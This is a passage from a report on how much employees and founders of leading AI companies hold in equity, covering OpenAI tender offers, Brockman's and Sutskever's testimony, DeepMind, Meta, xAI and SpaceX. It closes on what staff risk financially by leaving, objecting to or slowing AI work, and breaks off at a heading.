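Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that OpenAI itself bought the shares in August 2026, whereas outside investors were the buyers in earlier sales. The August sale valued the company at $852 billion, roughly the same as its March funding round. In September OpenAI was asking new investors to value it at $1.4 trillion or more, and in November some of them invested at a $1.25 trillion valuation. At that valuation, the $7 billion of stock that staff sold in August would have been worth about $10.3 billion. Selling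 reduced their risk, but the later gain on those shares went to the people who had kept theirs, along with the foundation and outside investors.

The tender offers help with one problem in valuing private companies, the gap between preferred and common shares that made Square's headline price misleading. In 2024 SoftBank paid staff the same price for their units as investors had paid in the previous funding round, so it must have thought the investors' extra guarantees were worth very little. But this evidence covers only the small part of the equity that was sold, and a buyer might have wanted a discount on a much larger amount.

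### What a holding has gained since 2024

OpenAI's valuation rose eightfold between the end of 2024 and November 2026, from $157 billion to $1.25 trillion. An employee who kept the same holding throughout gained less, because part of each valuation was cash that new investors had just put in. OpenAI raised $40 billion in the round that valued it at $300 billion, and $122 billion in the round that valued it at $852 billion. Before that money arrived, it was worth $260 billion and $730 billion. The growth of one holding is therefore roughly:

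(260 ÷ 157) × (500 ÷ 300) × (730 ÷ 500) × (1,250 ÷ 852) ≈ 5.9

The same method gives the gain from other starting points:

| When the employee had $1 million of equity | Valuation then | Worth at $1.25tn |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $157bn | $5.9m |
| Mid-2025 | $300bn | $3.6m |
| October 2025 | $500bn | $2.1m |
| August 2026 | $852bn | $1.5m |

These are probably slight overestimates, because OpenAI has issued shares for other purposes, such as grants to new staff. The calculation also assumes that units converted into shares at full value in 2025, and that no cap on returns had lowered the unit price before then.

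At Anthropic, $1 million of equity from the autumn of 2024 had grown to about $40 million by early December 2026. OpenAI equity grew less over the same period, mostly because the company started from a higher valuation, $157 billion in late 2024. The largest gains at OpenAI therefore went to people who had received their units earlier. The Information estimated that OpenAI had about 400 employees in 2023, when it was valued at $27 billion.

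### How much employees hold in total

OpenAI employees own about 25% of the company, according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, which covers testimony from May 2026. At OpenAI's valuation then of $852 billion, that stake was worth about $213 billion. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would be worth about $312 billion.

The employees' 25% may be slightly out of date. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its foundation had received 26%, and WIRED puts the foundation's stake at 27%. But on the day of the testimony, OpenAI valued that stake at about $200 billion, which is only 23.5% of the company's $852 billion valuation. The most likely explanation is that some published percentages predate the March funding round, when new investors' shares diluted everyone else's. If the employees' 25% also predates that round, they held about $183 billion in May rather than $213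 billion.

Estimating the average stake also requires guessing the number of staff, because the last published headcount, about 4,000, is from 2025. Excluding Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who holds nearly $30 billion, the average is $46 million using that headcount and the larger total. If the company had grown to 6,000 people by May and the smaller total is right, the average is $25 million. It would be lower if WIRED's "employees" include people who have left, such as the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, whose stake is worth $7 billion. The comparable average at Anthropic was about $44 million at its IPO price.

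At OpenAI, too, a typical employee must hold far less than the average, because staff who joined after 2024 received their equity at valuations of $157 billion or more.

### The $1.5 million average

The best-known figure for pay at OpenAI is its stock-based compensation in a single year, which averaged about $1.5 million per employee across a workforce of roughly 4,000. That was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before each went public. Berber Jin and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal made the comparison at the end of 2025, using financial data that OpenAI had shown to investors and figures from Equilar, a firm that collects data on pay. Low (2026) reproduces part of their article on his blog.

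The *Journal* also worked out how much of each company's revenue went on stock-based compensation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* gives the main results:

| Company | Stock-based compensation as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 projections) | 46.2% |
| Palantir | 32.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14.6% |
| Meta (Facebook) | 5.9% |
| Average of the 18 companies | about 6% |

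OpenAI's numbers are projections, but they fit Clark's report a few months earlier that the company expected revenue of $12.7 billion in 2025. 46.2% of that revenue would be $5.9 billion, or $1.47 million for each of 4,000 people.

Sources disagree about how OpenAI's average stock compensation compares with that of Google, the next most generous company. The *Journal*'s article says OpenAI's average is more than seven times what Google disclosed for 2003, the year before its IPO. TechSpot and Newser's *OpenAI Showers Workers With Record $1.5M Stock Packages* (2025) both say this ratio already accounts for inflation. Fore's *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026) puts Google's inflation-adjusted average at about $250,000, which would make OpenAI's six times as high. NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, a blog post from an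 employee-ownership organisation, says the ratio falls to about 4.5 after adjusting for inflation.

Google recorded $229 million of stock-based compensation in its 2003 accounts and had 1,628 employees at the end of that year, an average of about $141,000 each. US consumer prices rose by about 75% between 2003 and 2025, so that is $247,000 in 2025 money. OpenAI's average is 6.1 times as high, or 7.1 times if Google's total is divided by the 1,907 people it employed in March 2004, shortly before it filed for its IPO. Without adjusting for inflation, OpenAI's average is more than ten times Google's. The correct figure after inflation is therefore six or seven times, and NCEO seems to have adjusted for inflation twice.

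OpenAI was certainly far more generous than the 18 companies, but the true ratio is probably well below 34, because accounting rules kept much of those companies' employee equity out of the figures. Until 2006, American companies could usually record no cost for options priced at the shares' market value. Many later start-ups gave staff RSUs that became theirs only after a listing, and recorded no cost for them until the listing. Facebook, for example, recorded about $1 billion for such RSUs when it went public in 2012, and none of that is in its 5.9%. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, could sell units without a listing.

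The average also combines very different jobs. Fore reports that Tim Tully of the investment firm Menlo Ventures told Fortune that research scientists at a well-funded start-up could receive grants of $2 million to $4 million. If OpenAI's researchers received at least that much, people in other jobs must have received much less than the $1.5 million average. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expected its compensation costs to keep growing by $3 billion a year until 2030, partly because rivals such as Meta were recruiting its staff.

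None of this shows what an employee ended up with. A typical employee's $1.5 million grant from October 2025 would have been worth about $3.2 million at the November 2026 valuation, though most of it would not have vested yet.

### Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever

Musk's lawsuit produced the first confirmed figures for individuals. He accused Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of abandoning the company's nonprofit purpose to enrich themselves, so his lawyers had good reason to ask about their finances.

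Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI, testified on 4 May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*. WIRED puts it at more than $20 billion and perhaps up to $30 billion. At an $852 billion valuation, $30 billion is 3.5% of OpenAI, while each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 1.4% of Anthropic. At the November valuation, Brockman's stake would be worth about $44 billion, and a 10% change in OpenAI's value would change that by $4.4 billion.

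Newsday (2026) reported that he had put none of his own money into the company. He had told a prospective donor in 2015 that he would give $100,000, and acknowledged in court that he never did. He received his stake around the time OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, when, he testified, nothing suggested that the company would ever succeed financially. Like the early options at Anthropic, the stake was worth little when he received it, and it rose to $30 billion as the company grew.

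Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, focused on a line from Brockman's private journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dates the entry to 21 August 2018, but the judge's order sending the case to trial places it in September 2017, according to Fortune (2026). The 2017 date must be right, because Brockman was weighing whether to accept Musk as OpenAI's leader, calling the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and Musk had already left the board by August 2018.

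Brockman said the founders could either accept Musk's terms or reject them and build a for-profit company without him. He said that once he could reach a billion dollars, he would not care which they chose. Molo asked why, in that case, he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman replied that he and his colleagues had built OpenAI through "blood, sweat and tears" since Musk's departure, and that the foundation was now the best-funded nonprofit in history. Molo repeated the question several times, and the judge said Brockman "hasn't really answered" it. Brockman also told the court, "Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission," according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026).

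Brockman's journal is stronger evidence of what he was thinking than his testimony, because he wrote it privately at the time, whereas he testified in 2026 as a defendant who could lose his job and perhaps his stake. The journal shows that he considered his own wealth while choosing a structure for OpenAI, but he might have chosen the same structure anyway. The company needed far more money than donors were giving, and Musk himself had favoured a for-profit structure, according to OpenAI. The jury's verdict doesn't settle the question, since it concerned Musk's legal claims rather than Brockman's motives.

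The testimony also revealed Brockman's financial interests beyond his OpenAI shares. In the early days, part of his pay was a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, which manages Altman's personal investments. This gave OpenAI's president a financial tie to its chief executive. Brockman also invested in the chip maker Cerebras, the data-centre company CoreWeave and the fusion company Helion Energy, all of which signed major partnerships with OpenAI. He told the court he had been involved in the discussions about Cerebras and CoreWeave, and believed he had disclosed his holdings to a board member. These investments add to what he could gain from OpenAI's growth, because a large order from OpenAI can make a supplier more valuable.

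Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist, testified a week after Brockman. He confirmed a stake of roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). That would be about 0.8% of the company, worth some $10 billion at the November valuation. Sutskever took part in the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. He left OpenAI the following year and no longer has any say in how it is run, but he still gains when it does well.

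Both figures are rounded dollar amounts from sworn testimony, not share counts. The percentages above are correct only if the witnesses based those amounts on the $852 billion valuation.

### Sam Altman

Altman has said for years that he owns no equity in OpenAI, and he repeated this in an interview recorded on 11 September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He said his only exposure was a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Fore reports that OpenAI paid him $76,001 in 2024.

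Altman said that he wished he had taken the stock, because most people don't understand why someone would turn it down, and that his lack of equity had been "trust-destroying". Asked whether he did the job for power instead, he said that this "would be closer to true", and then described wanting the most interesting and impactful job in the world.

OpenAI's board discussed giving Sam Altman equity in 2024, after press reports of a possible 7% stake, but his statement implies that he had received none by September 2026. He could still receive a grant before or after an IPO. Each 1% of the company is worth $12.5 billion at the November valuation, so a 0.25% grant would be worth about as much as his entire fortune, which Forbes valued at $3.1 billion early in the year.

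Altman's fortune comes from other investments, including the payments company Stripe, the website Reddit and Helion. Helion is a partner of OpenAI, so he can gain from OpenAI's spending without owning its shares. Nobody has published how much of his Helion stake's value depends on that partnership, so his total exposure to OpenAI's success is unknown. It is very likely much smaller than Brockman's.

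Altman's position gives him unusual freedom to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its share price. In the same interview, he said the company would do so after going public, and that if the price then fell, "maybe it falls a lot". A 10% fall at the November valuation would cost OpenAI's employees up to $31 billion and Altman almost nothing directly. But he would have to carry out that policy with executives and researchers whose own wealth depended on the price, and keep enough of them from leaving.

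### Where the IPO stands

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, which regulators can review before the public sees it. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported that Altman ruled out a 2026 listing later that summer and told Fortune in September that the company would not rush. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) says, without naming its source, that the company now expects to go public in the first half of 2027.

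In September, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. When investors showed less interest than it had hoped, it lowered the targets to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Investors sent the first $11 billion on 6 November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), which cites Bloomberg, but the round was still open at the start of December. Investors have therefore paid for shares at the $1.25 trillion valuation, but they have bought less than 1% of the company so far, and others turned down a higher price two months earlier.

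Until the listing, employees who want cash have to wait for the next tender offer, and OpenAI decides when to hold it, who can sell and how much. A public prospectus would give exact share counts for several of the holdings estimated above, including Brockman's if he is still a senior executive. It would probably omit Sutskever's, because he is no longer an executive and owns far less than 5% of the company.

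## How much do people at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and newer AI companies stand to gain?

An engineer with $5 million of Anthropic stock owns part of a company that does little except build and sell AI models. An engineer with $5 million of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, mostly owns part of an advertising business. A 10% fall in the share price costs each of them $500,000, but trouble with an AI model is much less likely to cause such a fall at Alphabet. As a rough formula:

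Loss = stake × AI's part of the company's value × percentage fall in the value of the AI business.

If AI makes up a fifth of a company's value and the AI business loses half its worth, a $5 million stake in the company shrinks by $500,000. At a company that only does AI, the same stake would shrink by $2.5 million.

AI's contribution to the value of a company like Alphabet is hard to measure, because the company also uses AI in its older products. Investors sometimes want such a company to spend less on AI, and slowing the work could then raise the share price.

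### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, pays its staff in Alphabet RSUs. Once these vest, employees can sell the shares on the stock market. Google UK says one goal of its pay strategy is "to align employee and Alphabet Inc. stockholders' interests".

In May 2025, unnamed sources told Reuters that DeepMind had offered some top researchers packages worth $20 million a year. They said it had also tried to keep staff by granting extra stock outside the normal pay round and shortening vesting on some awards from four years to three. Nobody has published how many researchers benefited. Rival laboratories were doing much the same. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes "sky-high pay and strict noncompetes" as the usual way to keep researchers.

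These packages have not stopped people from leaving. Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by the data company Zeki Data that found OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining AI engineers while DeepMind, and to some extent Meta, were losing ground. Fortune's interviews with staff suggest that changes in DeepMind's character are one reason, and the growth of start-up equity is probably another. Alphabet's shares have risen about tenfold since Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, whereas Anthropic's rose about fortyfold in the two years to December 2026.

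Some of the largest sums at Google went to founders of start-ups whose technology it licensed and whose leaders it hired. In 2024 it paid about $2.7 billion in such a deal with Character.AI, which brought Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, back to Google. The press estimated his share at hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion in a similar deal with the coding company Windsurf. These payouts give recipients no further stake in Google's success unless they are made in Alphabet stock or used to buy it.

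Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, is one of the few people at the company whose terms are public. The package that Alphabet disclosed in March 2026 could pay him up to $692 million over three years:

| Part of the package | Maximum value |
|---|---|
| Salary | $6 million |
| RSUs that require only time worked | $84 million |
| Shares that depend on how Alphabet's stock performs against other large companies | $252 million |
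| Equity in Waymo (driverless cars) | $260 million |
| Equity in Wing (delivery drones) | $90 million |

Half of the maximum therefore depends on two smaller Alphabet companies. No part depends directly on Gemini, although Gemini's success would help the share price.

Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who returned to work on its AI models in 2023, probably has the largest personal stake of anyone working on Gemini. He owns roughly 5% to 6% of Alphabet, so if the company is worth $3.5 trillion, a 10% change in its value would change his wealth by about $20 billion. That is close to what one Anthropic co-founder's entire holding was worth at the IPO price.

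### What Demis Hassabis holds

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026. His holdings are unknown because Alphabet has never listed him among the people whose shares it must report.

Google's purchase of DeepMind gives a loose upper limit on what Hassabis made from the sale. According to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese commentary that draws on a biography and a documentary, the investor Peter Thiel paid $2.3 million for nearly half of the company in its early days, and Google later bought it for $650 million. Everyone else, including the three founders, the staff and later investors, would therefore have shared a little over half, or about $340 million, and Hassabis's part must have been well below that. Huxiu adds that he had already earned a few million pounds from a video-game company, so he was financially secure before he started DeepMind.

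If he received $50 million and put all of it into Google shares in 2014, the shares would be worth about $500 million now. If he took cash and invested it elsewhere, almost all his exposure to Alphabet would come from later pay. Public information is consistent with either possibility.

Hassabis's position also changed in a reorganisation that Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes his new job as a strategic chairman's role, with Koray Kavukcuoglu now leading the work on Gemini from California. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives Hassabis's new title as chief scientist of Alphabet. If Alphabet counts that as an executive office, he will have to report his shares publicly.

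Hassabis also leads Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to discover drugs and has outside investors. Any equity he has there could matter more to him than his Alphabet shares, because a small company's value can multiply more easily than Alphabet's. Isomorphic has not published the size of any stake he holds.

### How far Alphabet's share price depends on AI

In the last quarter of 2025, Google Services, which includes search, YouTube and subscriptions, brought in $95.9 billion of Alphabet's $113.8 billion in revenue, or 84%. Alphabet (2026) reported $17.7 billion for Google Cloud, which sells computing power and access to AI models. Cloud revenue was growing faster, at 48% a year compared with 14% for Services.

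These proportions understate how much of Alphabet's business depends on AI. Search now uses Gemini to answer questions, and if people asked ChatGPT or Claude instead, Google would lose advertising revenue as well as AI customers. The value of a DeepMind employee's stake therefore depends on whether Gemini keeps up with its rivals, even though most of Alphabet's money comes from elsewhere.

AI can also hurt the share price, as events in late October 2026 illustrate. Alphabet reported quarterly revenue of $127.6 billion, a quarter more than a year earlier. Its shares fell from $324.89 at the close to about $289 before the market opened the next morning (Wraight, 2026, *GOOGL Stock Drops 10% Overnight*). The company lost $482 billion of market value, its largest one-day loss ever. IBTimes UK's *Google Parent Alphabet Bleeds $482B in Single Day* (2026) attributed this to weaker search growth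 than investors had expected and rising infrastructure costs, despite strong demand for AI in the cloud business.

Alphabet has about 12.1 billion shares, so the loss came to roughly $40 a share, or 12%. A DeepMind researcher with $3 million of stock would have lost about $370,000 that day.

Alphabet planned to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026, mostly to support its AI work, and investors were partly reacting to that cost. A slower, cheaper programme of the kind a DeepMind employee might argue for might therefore have raised the share price, at least in the short run. It could also have lowered it, because investors would probably value Alphabet less if it fell behind and lost part of its search business. At Anthropic and OpenAI, almost the whole valuation depends on future sales of AI, so a lasting slowdown would be much more likely to reduce the value of people's stakes.

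Alphabet's staff also have an indirect interest in Anthropic, a rival. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents, though later funding rounds have probably reduced that percentage. Each 1% of Anthropic was worth about $16 billion on 3 December 2026. Even a 10% stake would make up less than a twentieth of Alphabet's value, so it barely affects how much an individual employee stands to gain.

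### What DeepMind's UK accounts reveal

The annual accounts of DeepMind's main British company give the best official figure for the cost of its staff. Its "staff costs and other related costs" came to £1,011.9 million in 2024, up 22% from £826.2 million in 2023, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*. DeepMind's earlier *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements* (2023) shows that the total includes stock-based compensation.

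Turning this into a cost per employee requires a headcount, which the accounts omit. Other Alphabet companies formally employ DeepMind's British workforce and charge the cost to the DeepMind company. FutureSearch puts the workforce at roughly 1,000 to 2,000, a rough outside estimate from 2026:

| Assumed number of employees | Cost per employee in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | £1.01 million |
| 1,500 | £675,000 |
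| 2,000 | £506,000 |

The true figure could be outside this range because DeepMind may have had fewer people in 2024 and some of the charges may cover staff abroad. Google's main UK company had 7,029 employees that year, according to City AM's *Google UK cuts 400 jobs as turnover nears £3bn*. Dividing DeepMind's costs by all of them would still give £144,000 each, but that is far too low because most of them do other work.

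For comparison, OpenAI's UK staff cost an average of about £2.3 million each in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*), and Anthropic's cost almost £560,000 each in 2024 (City AM, *Anthropic*). Both companies had far fewer employees in Britain than DeepMind, so a few expensive hires could move their averages a lot.

Equity made up 65% of those costs at OpenAI and 40% at Anthropic. If DeepMind's proportion was between the two, the average employee's equity cost Alphabet between £200,000 and £660,000 in 2024. This range covers only one year's awards, so it doesn't show the size of anyone's total stake. The accounts also combine junior staff with people on $20 million packages, and include costs that never reach an employee, such as the employer's social security payments.

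### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, recruited researchers for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The best-known figure for his offers came from a competitor, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more in yearly pay.

Altman had an interest in portraying those who left as mercenary and those who stayed as loyal. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior recruits had received offers that large, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Meta, called the claim that he had received a $100 million signing bonus "fake news". Neither statement rules out packages worth $100 million over several years.

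Reporters later obtained more detailed figures from people who knew about particular offers:

| Recipient | Reported value | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, according to Altman | $100 million signing bonus | paid at the start | A rival's claim, which Meta disputed |
| OpenAI researchers, according to WIRED | up to $300 million | four years | Unnamed sources; Meta said such reports misrepresented the packages |
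| Matt Deitke, a young AI researcher | about $250 million | four years, with up to $100 million in the first | Press report; he accepted |
| Ruoming Pang, head of Apple's AI models team | more than $200 million | several years | Press report; he accepted |
| Andrew Tulloch, co-founder of Thinking Machines | up to $1.5 billion | at least six years | Press report; Meta called it "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

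Meta has never published a contract, so none of these sums is confirmed, though the recipients' moves are public. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Tulloch's offer could be worth $1.5 billion with top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance. Meta's spokesman said of the offer that the value of any package depended on the share price rising. Tulloch turned Meta down that summer but joined in October on unpublished terms.

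Deitke's reported package averages $62.5 million a year. The median Meta employee received about $417,000 in 2024, so Deitke would earn about 150 times as much. Zuckerberg reportedly doubled the first offer after Deitke declined it. Even Meta was evidently very uncertain about the market price of a sought-after researcher.

Bloomberg reported that the packages combined salary, a signing bonus and Meta stock, and that much of the stock depended on staying for several years and on growth in Meta's market value. Tying stock to market value can make a person's exposure to the share price much larger than the size of the stake suggests. Suppose a researcher has $50 million of ordinary RSUs and will receive another $50 million of shares only if Meta's value is at least 20% higher in three years. She would have $59.5 million if it were 19% higher and about $110 million or more if it were 21% higher,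 so a small change in the share price near the threshold would be worth over $50 million to her.

But a Meta researcher has limited influence over that price. Advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue, and AI helps choose and target the ads. Delaying a powerful new model might cost Meta little of that revenue, so a delay would threaten a researcher's stake less than it would at a company that sells models. The researcher's reputation and future job offers may still depend on the model's success.

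Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI until June 2025, when Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of it and hired him to lead its AI work. Scale passed the money on to its shareholders. Forbes had estimated Wang's holding at about 14%, which would entitle him to about $2 billion. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, so a 10% change in its share price gains or loses him about $13 billion for every trillion dollars the company is worth.

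### Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's development of its own AI models, has not been among the few top executives whose pay the company must publish. He joined Microsoft in March 2024 with most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up he co-founded. Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its technology, and Inflection used the money to compensate its investors. How much Suleyman received, and how much Microsoft stock he holds, is unknown.

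Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, received $96.5 million in the year to June 2025, mostly in stock. Microsoft's share price also reflects its stake in OpenAI, which was about 27% after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. Microsoft's executives therefore gain when OpenAI does well, even though Suleyman is building models that compete with it.

### From xAI shares to SpaceX shares

Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in 2023, and its employees' equity has since gone through two mergers with other companies he controlled. On 28 March 2025 xAI took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt, so X's owners received about 29% of the combined company. On 2 February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

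Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, which the deal priced at $526.59. Some executives could take $75.46 in cash for each share instead. SpaceX then split its shares five for one on 4 May, a step that SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records along with the dates of the mergers. The table follows 100,000 xAI shares from the second merger to SpaceX's June 2026 IPO at $135 a share:

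| Date | SpaceX shares held | Price per share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2026, merger | 14,330 | $526.59 | $7.5 million |
| 4 May, after the split | 71,650 | $105.32 (merger price) | $7.5 million |
| June, IPO | 71,650 | $135.00 | $9.7 million |

The shares gained 28% in a little over four months, so an executive who took the cash missed that rise. After the X merger, the combined company's valuation went from $113 billion to $250 billion, or 2.2 times, but part of the increase was money from new investors. Including the 28% rise, xAI shares held from March 2025 until the IPO were therefore worth at most about 2.8 times their starting value. Staff awards that had not yet vested normally convert at the same ratio in such a merger and keep their old vesting dates.

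Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so the ratio did not come from bargaining between independent companies. A higher valuation for xAI would have favoured its staff and investors at the expense of SpaceX's. The IPO price does not show whether $250 billion was a fair valuation for xAI, because investors bought the rocket, satellite and AI businesses together.

The merger changed what xAI employees owned as well as what it was worth. AI made up a fifth of the combined valuation of $1.25 trillion. By the formula at the start of this section, an employee with $5 million of xAI shares would have lost $500,000 from a 10% fall in the value of the AI business before the merger, but only $100,000 afterwards. But the employee also took on the risk of a rocket failure or a decline at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

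AI accounts for a much larger share of SpaceX's spending than of its value. In the first quarter of 2026, it made up $7.72 billion of the company's $10.1 billion in capital spending, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, and the AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025. The whole company lost $4.9 billion that year on revenue of $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). As at Alphabet, a slower AI programme could improve short-term results, but investors who bought shares for the company's AI prospects might object.

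### Elon Musk's stake and pay awards

Musk has the largest personal stake of anyone at a leading AI company. After the IPO he was to hold 5.22 billion of SpaceX's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, according to CBS News' *SpaceX plans biggest stock market debut ever*. He would have 82.4% of the votes, including 81.1 percentage points from Class B shares, according to SpaceX's filing. The remaining 1.3 points imply that he would also hold about 840 million ordinary Class A shares, which would bring his total to about 6.06 billion. At $135 a share, his stake would be worth $818 billion.

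That figure probably overstates what he already owns, because it seems to include shares that he must still earn. The SpaceX board has given him two performance awards totaling about 1.3 billion shares. Without those, he has about 4.76 billion shares, worth $643 billion at the IPO price. Forbes' estimate before the IPO, as reported by CBS News, was $542 billion. At the price used in the xAI merger, his shares come to $501 billion without the awards and $638 billion with them, so the Forbes figure fits better if the awards are excluded.

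On the lower count, Musk gains or loses $64 billion when SpaceX's value changes by 10%. That is more than 30 times what an Anthropic co-founder would gain or lose from a 10% change in Anthropic's value at its IPO price. SpaceX made up about 66% of Musk's fortune before its IPO, based on Forbes's estimate of $826 billion for the total. Much of the rest was in Tesla, which also develops AI for cars and robots.

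The larger award is one billion shares in 15 parts. To receive them, Musk must still work for SpaceX when it reaches a series of market values and has a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. Westfield's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026), a summary of the prospectus, reports that his pay is also tied to data centres in orbit, and estimates that the two awards could be worth about $737 billion. That would require a share price of around $566, which would value the company at more than $7 trillion. At $135 a share, the two awards would be worth $176 billion.

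The Mars condition may not be met in Musk's working life, so the award should add little to any estimate of his wealth. The orbital data centres are a more practical goal, and they give him a direct financial reason to expand computing power for AI, in addition to the strong one he already has from his existing shares.

### The other people at SpaceX

Hiive, a platform for trading shares in private companies, estimated that SpaceX's IPO would create about 4,400 millionaires. Most of them do not work on AI. SpaceX had been giving stock to its staff for two decades before it bought xAI, and *How the historic SpaceX IPO is turning everyday workers into overnight millionaires* (Revell, 2026) describes winners ranging from rocket designers to baristas. Like Hill's count for Anthropic, Hiive's estimate depends on assumptions about how shares are spread among staff.

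At the IPO price of $135, about 7,400 SpaceX shares were worth $1 million. To have that much, someone who came from xAI needed shares worth about $780,000 at the February merger. Many of xAI's researchers may well have had enough, but neither company has published a breakdown. SpaceX also reserved up to 5% of the shares in the offering, worth $3.75 billion, for certain employees and other people whom its executives chose. These buyers had to pay the full IPO price, so they gained only if the price rose afterwards.

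Eleven people co-founded xAI with Musk, and most had left by the spring of 2026. Their stakes could be among the largest held by any AI researchers, but no filing discloses their size.

### Newer American companies

Founders of the newest laboratories may hold much larger percentages than Anthropic's co-founders do, because fewer investors have diluted them. Their companies are private, and none has published a list of owners. All that outsiders can do is multiply a valuation by a guess:

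| Company | Valuation | Value of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion (April 2025) | $320 million |
| Thinking Machines | $12 billion (July 2025) | $120 million |

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. Within a year the company was valued at $32 billion, with a few dozen employees at most and no product on sale. His OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion in May 2026. He would need to own 22% of Safe Superintelligence, at its 2025 valuation, to match that, so his stake in OpenAI may have been worth more than his stake in the company he runs. His co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in the summer of 2025, and how much of his stake he kept is unknown.

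Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in early 2025 and raised about $2 billion in its first funding round. The company paid some technical staff base salaries of $450,000 to $500,000 that year, according to American visa filings. Equity comes on top of that and could easily be worth more. A researcher with 0.1% of the company would have had a stake worth $12 million at the July 2025 valuation. WIRED reported that Meta had offered some of the staff between $200 million and $500 million over four years, and that they had refused. They may have expected their equity to be worth more, or cared more about the work or their colleagues.

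In August 2026 several of Google's most senior AI researchers, including Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left to found Discovery Loop. They gave up regular grants of Alphabet stock, which they could sell immediately, for founders' shares that they may not be able to sell for years. What percentage of the company each of them owns is not public.

### Chinese developers

Two Chinese model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Each was worth about $6.5 billion at its IPO price. A founder's 10% stake in either company would have been worth about $650 million, roughly a thirtieth of the value of each Anthropic co-founder's 1.4% stake at Anthropic's IPO. MiniMax's share price roughly doubled on its first day of trading, which would have raised the value of a 10% stake to about $1.3 billion.

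Hong Kong's disclosure rules make the largest holdings in companies listed there easier to track than those at Google or Meta. Directors, chief executives and anyone who holds 5% or more of a listed company's voting shares must disclose their interests in it. As at Google and Meta, ordinary researchers' holdings may not appear in the filings.

DeepSeek, whose low-cost models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was still private at the time. Chinese company records showed that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled about 84% of it, so his percentage was much clearer than Hassabis's or Sutskever's, but the company's value was very uncertain. When Bloomberg asked founders and AI experts in early 2025 what DeepSeek was worth, their answers ranged from $1 billion to more than $150 billion, which would put Liang's stake at anywhere from about $840 million to more than $126 billion.

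## What would an employee lose by leaving, objecting or slowing the work?

An employee of an AI company who thinks the work has become too dangerous can resign, object, or try to get the company to slow down. Each act puts a different part of the person's stake at risk:

| Act | What the person could lose | What the loss depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Unvested equity, and sometimes vested options | The vesting schedule and the deadline for using options |
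| Objecting | The job, access to later share sales and, under some contracts, vested equity | How the employer reacts |
| Slowing the work | Part of the value of every share, vested or not | Whether the work really slows, and what investors make of it |

Some people combine these acts, for example by resigning and publishing their reasons, and they then risk more than one kind of loss.

### Leaving

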